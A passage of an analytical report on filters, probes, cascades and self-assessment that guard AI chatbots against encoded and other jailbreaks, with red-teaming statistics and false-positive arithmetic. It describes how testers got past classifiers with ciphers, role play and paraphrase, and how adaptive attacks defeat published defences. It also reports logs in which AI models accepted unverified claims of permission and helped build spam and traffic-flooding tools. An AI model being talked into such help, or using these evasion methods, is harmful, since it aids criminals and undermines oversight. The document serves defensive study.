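Both changes lowered the attack success rate in tests, and combining them lowered it most. The new loss did better than the one used to train the 2025 classifiers. A probe on all the model's layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers let through more.

These results come from about 7,000 exchanges that red-teamers wrote to obtain information about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe stopped more attacks than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as many as the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point, even if the model had already written something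 harmful, so attacks may succeed more often than these results show.

### Can a probe detect what an encoded prompt means?

To comply with a request in Base64, the protected model must first interpret it, and some trace of the meaning should appear in the model's activations. A probe reads those activations, so it might detect the request without a decoder. Probes would also keep pace with the model automatically, since a probe trained on a new model that could read ROT13 would have access to the meaning that model decoded. This would achieve much of the parity between safeguards and capabilities that Wei and colleagues called for in 2023, at almost no cost.

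This is still a hypothesis for ordinary encoded prompts. A probe learns its weights from examples, most of which may be in plain language. When the model decodes a cipher, the harmful meaning could produce a different pattern of activations, which those weights would miss. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

The closest test gives the idea some support. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) studied a service that lets customers train a copy of a model on their own data. A malicious customer can use this to teach the model a cipher, then send it harmful requests in that cipher. Youstra and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the last token, and the probes accurately detected harmful behaviour even in ciphers and cipher families absent from their training data. The test also included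 models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, so a probe could not succeed by flagging every fine-tuned model.

But a model fine-tuned on a cipher may process it differently from one given the cipher for the first time in a prompt. Youstra and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final answer. That is plausible, but an attacker only needs to keep one weighted sum of those activations below a threshold.

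### Combining a probe with a classifier

A second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks will get past both.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how three filters ranked the red-teaming exchanges from least to most suspicious. The two external classifiers, both fine-tuned language models, ranked them fairly similarly. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger external classifier's, although all three filters were trained on the same kind of data. This suggests that the probe uses information that a small model can't easily get from the text alone.

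Combining the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external classifiers helped only slightly. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. The effect is probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

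The production system, which Cunningham and colleagues designed to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe twice:

1. The probe screens every exchange while the model writes.
2. If its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange also goes to an external classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier and stops the answer if the result is too high.

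Suppose a guest asks which herbs go well with the house sauce. The probe gives a score of 2, enough for escalation, but the classifier gives −3. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below the final threshold of 0, so the guest gets an answer. A higher probe score could have raised the total above the threshold despite the classifier's low score. This was impossible in the earlier cascade, where the final decision depended only on the second stage.

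Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow" deployment, which recorded its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the formula for cascades gives an average cost of about 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

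The last column in this table is an estimate. It assumes that the older pair in the comparison added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the original 2025 system did.

| System | Computation compared with the older pair | Estimated addition to the cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 7% |
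| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The final system is about 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the system's cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, close to the estimate in the table. The percentage would be higher for a smaller, cheaper model, because the external classifier costs the same whichever model it protects.

### The first stage at OpenAI and Google

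OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage identifies the topic. Cunningham and colleagues quote the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on that model, which describes a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is about biology. Only biology-related content goes on to the second stage, a more expensive reasoning monitor.

Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, because a cleverly worded request for a pathogen is still about biology. But a first stage that filters by topic also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage, so the saving depends on how much of the traffic is about biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to obtain forbidden content, which is harder but should pass on fewer harmless questions. Encodings could defeat either design. For example, a topic filter that can't decode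 a message can't detect that it is about biology.

Google uses probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind them, which tested only prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks, not its answers. They found that a probe that works on short prompts can fail almost completely on very long ones.

The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If ten harmful tokens are hidden among 900,000 tokens of ordinary program code, they hardly affect that average. Taking the highest score of any token avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a prompt that long almost always contains some harmless token with a high score. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise similar to Anthropic's. Their probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens it rates as informative, and then takes the highest average.

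| Classifier | Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average over the prompt | 0.5% | 99% | 70% |
| Probe, weighted average over the prompt | 0.0% | 88% | 2.4% |
| Same type of probe, highest single tokens | 44% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

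The probes in this table were trained only on short prompts. Adding long ones also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The last column covers known ways of transforming a harmful prompt, such as adding a string of gibberish, and doesn't test encodings in particular. Probe design matters a lot here. The simplest probe missed 14% of short attacks in plain form and 70% after these transformations.

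Google's cascade has two thresholds. It passes prompts whose probe score is below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. If the thresholds were 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a restaurant guest's request for a table might score 0.02 and pass without reaching the language model. Anthropic's system escalates everything above its threshold, even when the probe is already confident.

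With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because Flash misjudged some clear cases that the probe got right. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain. The error rate also reflects Google's priorities, since it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An operator with different priorities might choose another system.

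The chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. In such cases, a cascade is limited by the probe, because Flash never sees the exchanges that the probe confidently misjudges.

### Self-assessment

The protected model can also judge a conversation itself. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports:

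- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence reason

The assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory (the KV cache). Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens, whereas an external classifier would have to read the whole conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026) that the additional computation is less than 2%. Users do not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation.

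On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so an encoded request that both failed to flag would not count as a miss.

In a comparison of four model sizes reported by 凤凰网, the share of harmful conversations the method caught rose from about 16% with the smallest model to 96% with the largest, at the same false-positive rate. Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data to test whether the model could recognise kinds of misuse it had not been taught to report. Its results in those categories barely fell. A model that can read a new cipher might therefore recognise harmful content written in it without training on that cipher, although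 these experiments did not test ciphers.

A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for automatic blocking in most services. If the restaurant received ten attempts to get the recipe among 10,000 legitimate messages, the system might catch eight, but over 90% of its flags would be false alarms. Anthropic instead uses the assessments to find customers who repeatedly misuse its models. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the day's flags by organisation each night and refers accounts with many serious flags to the safety team. One investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer.

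In a test that 凤凰网 describes, using the monitor to block answers directly reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. This is partly because a blocked attacker learns which wording caused the block and can try another. Silent monitoring gives no such feedback, but it can't prevent the first harmful answer. It therefore works better against a scam operation that needs thousands of answers than against an attacker who needs only one recipe.

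*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that self-assessment relies on a model to report on a conversation in which it may just have been deceived. If a guest convinces a restaurant's chatbot that he is the new cook, it may give him the sauce recipe and then report that nothing improper happened. A small external classifier understands less, but it is separate from the chatbot the guest deceived.

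The objection is reasonable, but a model that was persuaded to answer may still judge the conversation correctly afterwards, because assessment is a separate task with its own training. 凤凰网 reports that in the first phase of that training, Claude learned from assessments written by the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, and that the training did not reward or penalise the answers in the conversation itself. A model may therefore comply because a Base64 prompt failed to trigger a refusal, then recognise the harm when asked about it directly. It is less likely to recognise the harm if the prompt gave it a false reason to think the request was legitimate.

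The 78% figure does not answer the objection, which concerns only conversations in which Claude helped, because the figure also includes those in which it refused. An attacker could also add instructions to the prompt to influence the self-assessment, as with any language model that reads untrusted text. O'Shei expects operators to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model cannot override. An external classifier offers some of the same independence if it can read the conversation.

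### What a small operator can run

A restaurant that rents its chatbot from a provider cannot add a probe because it has no access to the model's activations. It can run external filters, and because it has little traffic, cost is less of a problem than it is for Anthropic or Google. Ahmed and colleagues measured 255 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 2. At that speed, checking 10,000 prompts a day one after another would take about 43 minutes, and checking every answer would take about as long again if the answers are of similar length. The restaurant therefore doesn't need a cascade to save money. For a service that receives a million prompts a day, checking the prompts alone would take about 71 hours of computing time, or three machines running around the clock.

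Reducing the delay for guests may be a better reason to use a cascade. Llama Guard takes a quarter of a second to check a message, while decoding takes almost no time. If the restaurant ran only fast checks like decoding on every message and sent 5% to Llama Guard, the average delay would be about 13 milliseconds. But no guard model would check the other 95%, and saving a quarter of a second doesn't justify that gap. The restaurant can also start the chatbot and the prompt check at the same time and hold back the answer until the check is complete. This hides most of the delay, but the chatbot will generate some answers that no guest receives.

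A specialised guard model may not be the best choice. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compares specialised screening systems with recent general-purpose models given a simple instruction, using prompts that cover 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. The general-purpose models did better. Some of the specialised systems flagged a harmful question when it came with a jailbreak but often missed the same kind of question in plain words, which suggests that they responded mainly to the form of a jailbreak and little to the content.

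The general-purpose model has to be capable enough, however. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini models, wrongly flagged 26% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and missed 55% of long attacks. Flash wrongly flagged 14% and missed 6%. A stronger model can also decode more formats by itself. A restaurant whose messages are short may be able to afford a stronger model even if it costs as much per message as the chatbot.

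An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can train a probe on the model's activations. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that takes a weighted average over the whole prompt performs very well when the training data resemble the real traffic. A restaurant's messages are short and fairly uniform, so the problems with very long prompts would rarely arise. Collecting suitable training examples, including harmless messages that contain codes or odd spelling, is harder.

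Operators can test their filters before using them on customers. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) shows how to run a filter configuration on a local machine against large public collections of risky prompts. The restaurant should add a sample of its own past messages to such a test, encode some of them, and measure the delay on the hardware it will use for customers.

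## How much do filters add to a model that already refuses?

A safety-tuned model refuses most plainly worded harmful requests by itself, so a filter is worth adding only if it stops attacks that the model fails to refuse. Anthropic has published detailed measurements of this added protection for the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

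### A fixed list of 10,000 jailbreaks

In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues added two classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one to screen prompts and one to screen answers. Anthropic reports that the safety-tuned model alone gave harmful answers to 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, and that adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%.

All the prompts are versions of ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues generated them by combining published jailbreaks, attacks that Anthropic's testers had found, and text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewording by a language model. They then discarded every prompt that failed against a model without safety training, which explains much of the 86%.

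The list includes prompts that use ciphers, but its description doesn't give their share. Both percentages are averages over all kinds of attack, so the success rate for encoded prompts alone could be well above or below 4.4%. The system refused over 95% of a subset of 5,681 prompts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

Before scoring, a language model turned any encoded answer, such as one in Base64, into plain English. A second model then compared the answer with a rubric, a list of the points that a model without safeguards would cover. An answer counted as harmful if it addressed the original question and covered at least a quarter of those points, with at least two distinct harmful topics.

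The 4.4% is slightly too low for two reasons, though neither changes the result much. Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds partly by their results on the jailbreak prompts themselves. They also judged complete answers, which ignores the harmful text that leaked before the cutoff in 1.17% of attacks. Counting those attacks would bring the figure closer to 5.6%.

Safety training stopped 14% of these attacks, and the classifiers then stopped 95% of those that remained. A sample of prompts from human testers gives similar proportions. Those prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training, 14% against the safety-tuned model, and 0.5% once both classifiers were in place. Safety training removed about 13% of the successes, and the classifiers removed 96% of the rest. The 16% starting rate was low, probably because the testers changed the meaning of the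 questions to get past the filters.

Both sets understate the value of safety training because they consist of attacks designed to defeat it. GPT-4 complied only 3% of the time on the plain requests in Wei and colleagues' 2023 test, so a filter could add little there.

### The first human test

Before the automated test, Anthropic had paid people to attack a prototype. It invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and 183 of them were active. They tried to make the prototype answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten.

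The participants spent over 3,000 hours on the task. The best estimate, based partly on their own accounts, is 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best single report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

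A partial answer still helps an attacker. Sharma and colleagues estimate how much with a simple model of a task whose steps must all succeed. They assume a step has a 95% chance of success with full information and a 50% chance with half the detail. Their best participant's results suggest full information for 60% of steps and partial information for the other 40%, so an average step succeeds 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of the time. A ten-step task then succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 60% for someone with an unguarded model. The estimate doesn't account for asking again after a mistake, which would narrow the gap.

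The test showed that classifiers can resist a large group of motivated people, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which almost no operator would accept.

Participants tried encodings and many other methods, but the most successful reports relied mainly on harmless-sounding paraphrases and very long answers. Long answers scored well because they happened to touch on many rubric points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was easier to beat than the classifiers.

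### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least the first question. They spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Then four participants did. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline universal one, which needed changes for some questions and parts of the answer in the prompt. The most successful strategies this time included ciphers and encodings, role play, and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

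Chance alone could explain the difference in results between the demonstration version and the prototype, so they don't establish that the demonstration version was weaker. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would find an average of about 1.3 in the 4,720 hours spent on the prototype, and would find none about 28% of the time.

The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it found.

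### Four systems compared

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of the system: the original pair of classifiers, the exchange classifier that judges prompt and answer together, and the two cascades. Testers again had eight questions, all related to weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions and each answer earned at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model's.

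The last column divides the 21 vulnerabilities among the four systems in proportion to the number of attempts on each. It shows the counts to expect if all four were equally strong.

| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Expected if equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
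| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The counts are too small to support Cunningham and colleagues' ranking of the fourth system as the most robust. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the third, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none nearly half the time. The single vulnerability they found is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, and the top of that range is higher than the first system's rate.

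The exchange classifier's advantage over the original pair is also uncertain on its own. At the original pair's rate, it would have had about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the original pair. Equally strong systems would produce such a lopsided split less than 5% of the time.

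Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats every attempt as independent. A tester may send thousands of prompts while developing one jailbreak, and one talented person can produce several findings. With only 21 findings, a few good testers joining or leaving could change the order.

The four systems also protected three different models, whose own refusals may not be equally strong. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this difference matters little for the first two systems, because the classifiers largely determine how robust each system is. That fits the earlier results, in which safety training stopped only about an eighth of the attacks.

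For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with their rubrics. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The higher top reward and the examples should help testers find serious flaws, but someone with an attack that worked on six questions had less reason to report it. The net effect could be positive or negative.

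The number of universal jailbreaks shows the same trend as the table. Four of the 13 attacks on the original pair got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. One such attack worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme for the third system got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort. The absence of a universal jailbreak from the fourth system's results is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

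The four tests show that breaking these systems takes many hours of skilled work. An attacker who only copies a Base64 prompt from a website would probably fail.

### Why fixed lists flatter a defence

In the automated test in 2025, no single transformation could get answers to all ten questions. In the public challenge of February 2025, people found a universal jailbreak for a similar system within a week. The main difference is that the people could react to what the system did.

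If each new disguise had an independent 4.4% chance of getting a harmful answer, somebody who tried 50 of them would have about an 89% chance of at least one success. Attempts are not really independent, since many fail for the same reason. But a person can also learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt, which a test using a list written in advance doesn't measure.

Developers also tend to fit their defences to the lists, even without meaning to, by training on similar attacks and adjusting thresholds until the score looks good. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting, and recommend regular tests with people.

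The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the 12 defences were filters, and attacks still succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant filter.

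These figures do not carry over directly to Anthropic's classifiers. Three of the four filters were small classifiers, far less capable than a version of Claude Haiku, and the filters faced prompt injections, not encoded jailbreaks. The automated attacker also received each filter's confidence score, which an operator would normally keep secret. Most importantly, Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all and deliberately set no tight limit on computing resources, whereas Anthropic's tests give some idea of how long breaking one takes.

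*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern with a weaker effect. Three defences that let through few attacks on a fixed test let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, while Nasr and colleagues had achieved attack success rates of at least 71% against each of the same three. Differences in the models and test cases may explain part of the gap. The result of an adaptive test also depends on how strong the attacker is, so the success rate it measures is a minimum.

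### How often real attackers use encodings

All these tests measure what attackers can do when asked to break a filter, but criminals with a job to finish may behave differently. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, released in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, is the best recent evidence on this. It analyses logs of prompts that malicious users sent to AI models, mostly while writing attack software, running criminal operations or looking for vulnerabilities.

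Talos writes that it "did not encounter any sophisticated encoding". Most of the time, users claimed to have permission, and the model complied. They said they owned the equipment, or that the task was part of a security competition. Some split a task into harmless-looking pieces or used neutral words for what they wanted.

One man was building a platform for bulk e-mail, and the AI objected that the recipients had never signed up. When he replied that they were former users of his own site, the AI dropped its objection without checking, although the names of the datasets contradicted him. Another user was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and the AI began to resist only after it had supplied the basic version.

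The logs are not a representative sample. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the hackers exposed them accidentally, so careful attackers are probably under-represented. The logs also cover only cyber work, largely in coding tools. A claim of permission is plausible there because security professionals make the same requests every day, but it would be much less convincing in a request about nerve agents. This difference may explain why ciphers did well in Anthropic's chemical-weapons challenge but hardly appear in the Talos logs.

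Talos also does not report how many prompts used each technique, and "sophisticated" does not rule out an occasional Base64 string. The safest reading is that encodings were rare because attackers did not need them. If developers make models less likely to accept unsupported claims, some attackers may turn to encodings.

For most operators, this is a reason to deal with plain-language deception first. The restaurant's chatbot will get more guests who claim to be the new cook than guests who ask for the recipe in Base64. A filter that judges the whole conversation, and a rule that the chatbot never grants privileges on a guest's word alone, would probably help more than another decoder. Basic protection against common encodings is still worthwhile because it requires few resources.

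The priorities change if one success could do great damage. Cisco Talos found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Beginners produced crude tools they could barely maintain, while experts built highly effective platforms for breaking into systems. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 attackers use plain claims and cause one unit of damage each, while the other uses an encoding and causes 10,000. A filter that stopped only the plain claims would stop 99.9% of the attackers but prevent only about 9% of the damage. Skilled attackers can also publish what they find, so an encoding that took an expert 100 hours to work out may take everyone else a minute to copy.

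### Training the model on encoded requests

If safety training misses encoded requests because it contains too few of them, a developer could encode thousands of harmful requests in many ways and train the model to refuse them. The model would need no separate decoder, because a model that can comply with an encoded request can already decode it. In Nguyen and colleagues' small test, two models from 2025 already decoded harmful Base64 prompts and refused them with a warning.

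Models trained to refuse can struggle with disguises that their training did not include. Claude v1.3, for example, resisted role play but not Base64. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the benefits of training a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to program code. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that relied on training against known attacks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them 96% to 100% of the time.

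*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also describes such training as brittle when the examples cover too few strategies. Experience with image classifiers suggests a better method, in which a program keeps searching for new attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues point out that even this has protected models meaningfully only against the range of attacks the program searches.

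Much of this criticism applies to filters too, because developers also train classifiers on examples of attacks. A filter's advantage is mainly practical. Its developer can retrain and replace it without changing the model that customers use, and can adjust its threshold in seconds. Because the filter only does screening, making it stricter does not make the chatbot worse at other tasks, such as booking tables.

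Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This is useful, but the figure covers one known technique and gives little indication of how the classifier would handle new ones.

Filters cannot replace safety training. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested open models with and without added defences. The defences helped against simple attacks but did less against long, complex ones, and the study concludes that external filtering alone is not enough. A developer should therefore include a wide range of encodings in safety training and still keep a filter. An operator who rents a model has to rely on the developer for the training.

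### Whether both layers fail on the same prompts

A filter is most useful when it catches harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. A simple filter may add little against encoded prompts, because mismatched generalisation can defeat both the filter and the model's refusals.

Encoding can remove most of the protection a filter adds. In earlier plain-English tests, GPT-4 complied with 3% of harmful requests, and Llama Guard missed 18% of such requests. If their errors were independent, about 0.5% would get past both. In Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Llama Guard missed 97.5%, so about 33% would get past both and the filter would add almost nothing. A decoding layer that restored Llama Guard's plain-English performance would cut the 33% to about 6%. The figures come from different prompts and models of different ages, so they only illustrate the size of the effect.

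Sharma and colleagues added the layers in a fixed order: safety training, then the prompt classifier, then the answer classifier. Their results show how much each layer contributed after the ones before it, but not how many attacks the classifiers would have stopped without safety training. The results therefore cannot be used to measure how much the layers overlap.

Layers that use different information, such as a prompt filter and an answer filter, or a probe and an external classifier, should fail on fewer of the same prompts. But an attacker who adapts will look for prompts that defeat every layer. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several filters, so multiplying the failure rates of separate layers underestimates how often such an attacker will succeed.

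Operators can measure how often the model and the filter fail on the same prompts in their own systems. Suppose the restaurant encodes 100 requests for the sauce recipe. The chatbot alone reveals the recipe in 30 cases, and the filter alone misses 40 of the prompts. If the errors are independent, about 12 requests will get past both. If the filter misses every prompt that the chatbot answers, all 30 will get through and the filter adds nothing. The restaurant can tell these cases apart only by recording both results for every prompt, and it should include some encodings that are new to both layers.

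## How many legitimate requests do the filters block?

Encoded attacks are so rare that even an accurate filter may block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a large chatbot service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are encoded attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests will flag 99 attacks and about 100,000 legitimate requests, so only about one flagged request in a thousand is an attack.

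### Base rates

The base rate is the share of all requests that are attacks, here one in 100,000. It largely determines what a flag is worth:

share of flags that are attacks = (a × d) / (a × d + n × f)

Here a is the number of attacks, d is the share of them that the filter catches, n is the number of legitimate requests, and f is the false-positive rate. Raising d from 99% to 100% would catch one more attack but leave all 100,000 false alarms. Lowering f helps much more, but it would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one legitimate request in 100,000, for half of the flags to be attacks.

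An operator can get closer to that by sending flagged requests to a second filter and blocking only what both filters flag. This table assumes that the second filter also catches 99% of the attacks it receives.

| Arrangement | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Second filter clears 99% of false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
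| Second filter clears 90% of false alarms | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. The second filter receives only the legitimate requests that the first misclassified, and both could misclassify a message full of Base64 or chemical names.

Anthropic's cascade with a probe did well by this measure. Cunningham and colleagues found that it escalated about 5.5% of real traffic to its second stage and would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. At 10 million requests a day, those rates would mean 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the requests were attacks, at least 4,900 of the refusals would block legitimate requests.

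False alarms also affect some people much more than others, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. If a rate of 0.05% applied evenly, someone who sends 20 requests a day would get a false alarm about once every 100 days. If all the false alarms were on the 1% of requests that concern chemistry, the rate for those requests would be 5%, and a chemist who sends 20 of them a day would get about one false alarm a day.

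### Harmless text that looks encoded

Many people have ordinary reasons to send text that resembles an encoded attack:

| Legitimate text | Why a filter might flag it |
|---|---|
| Program code | Short tokens, rare combinations of symbols |
| Base64 in e-mail attachments and settings files | The same form as an encoded request |
| Ciphers and word puzzles | Resemblance to an attempt to agree on a code |
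| Tables and decorative borders | Rows of symbols, as in ASCII art |
| Languages with little training text, such as Zulu | Words split into many tokens, and a history of use in attacks |
| Security work | Scrambled code copied from real attacks |

As with Base64, a filter whose only Zulu training examples are disguised attacks could block any Zulu text, including a guest's question about when the restaurant opens.

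There are few measurements for harmless encoded text, because the tests of DecipherGuard and Reflex-Guard left it out and Xiang and colleagues did not report it separately. Zychlinski and Kainan tested a filter based on characters per token by encoding prompts from general collections, many of them presumably harmless. The filter flagged nearly all of the encoded versions, so if it were used to block messages, it would stop almost every harmless message written entirely in Base64.

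An operator can fill this gap by testing the filter on its own messages, but it needs a fairly large sample to establish a low rate. If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless messages, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred harmless Base64 messages without an alarm would therefore show that the rate is under about 1%, and 6,000 would show that it is under about 0.05%. The restaurant may never receive 6,000 such messages, but it can generate them by encoding old bookings and allergen questions.

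The sample also needs enough of each kind of text. If 10 of 6,000 legitimate test messages are in Base64 and the filter blocks all 10 and nothing else, the overall false-positive rate is only 0.17%.

### Refusal rates of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic for five versions of its classifiers against weapons-related requests. The last column shows how many refusals each rate would produce in 10 million requests.

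| System | Protected model | Refusal rate | Refusals per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system of 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers, later version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

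The rates come from different settings. Sharma and colleagues gave the 0.38% as an increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers. For the later systems, Cunningham and colleagues give the share of requests refused. In their appendix, they say these figures come from the first week after deployment, but for the cascade with a probe, their main text gives the rate from the shadow deployment, which blocked nothing. People who are not blocked have no reason to rephrase a request and try again, so this rate could be lower than it would be in normal use.

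Cunningham and colleagues compare the last system's refusal rate of 0.050% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, an almost eightfold improvement. Most of that improvement already appears in the second row, a later version of the older design that still had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Different thresholds, training data, traffic or ways of counting could account for that part of the drop. The last system, a cascade with a probe, had a refusal rate about a third lower than the second-row system's.

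A test on public conversations would not have predicted these rates accurately. Cunningham and colleagues set both the later pair and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the pair refused 0.073%, almost twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

All five figures are refusal rates, not strictly false-positive rates, because they include refusals of real attacks. When attacks are rare, the two rates are nearly the same. In any case, the refusal rate is an upper limit on the share of requests that are wrongly refused.

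The cascade with a probe had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses in red-teaming, but it refused 1,400 more requests per 10 million than the cascade of two external classifiers. There are too few red-teaming results to tell whether it protects better than that cascade. The evidence that it uses less computation is much stronger, and the reduction may be reason enough for an operator to accept the additional refusals.

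### Safety margins

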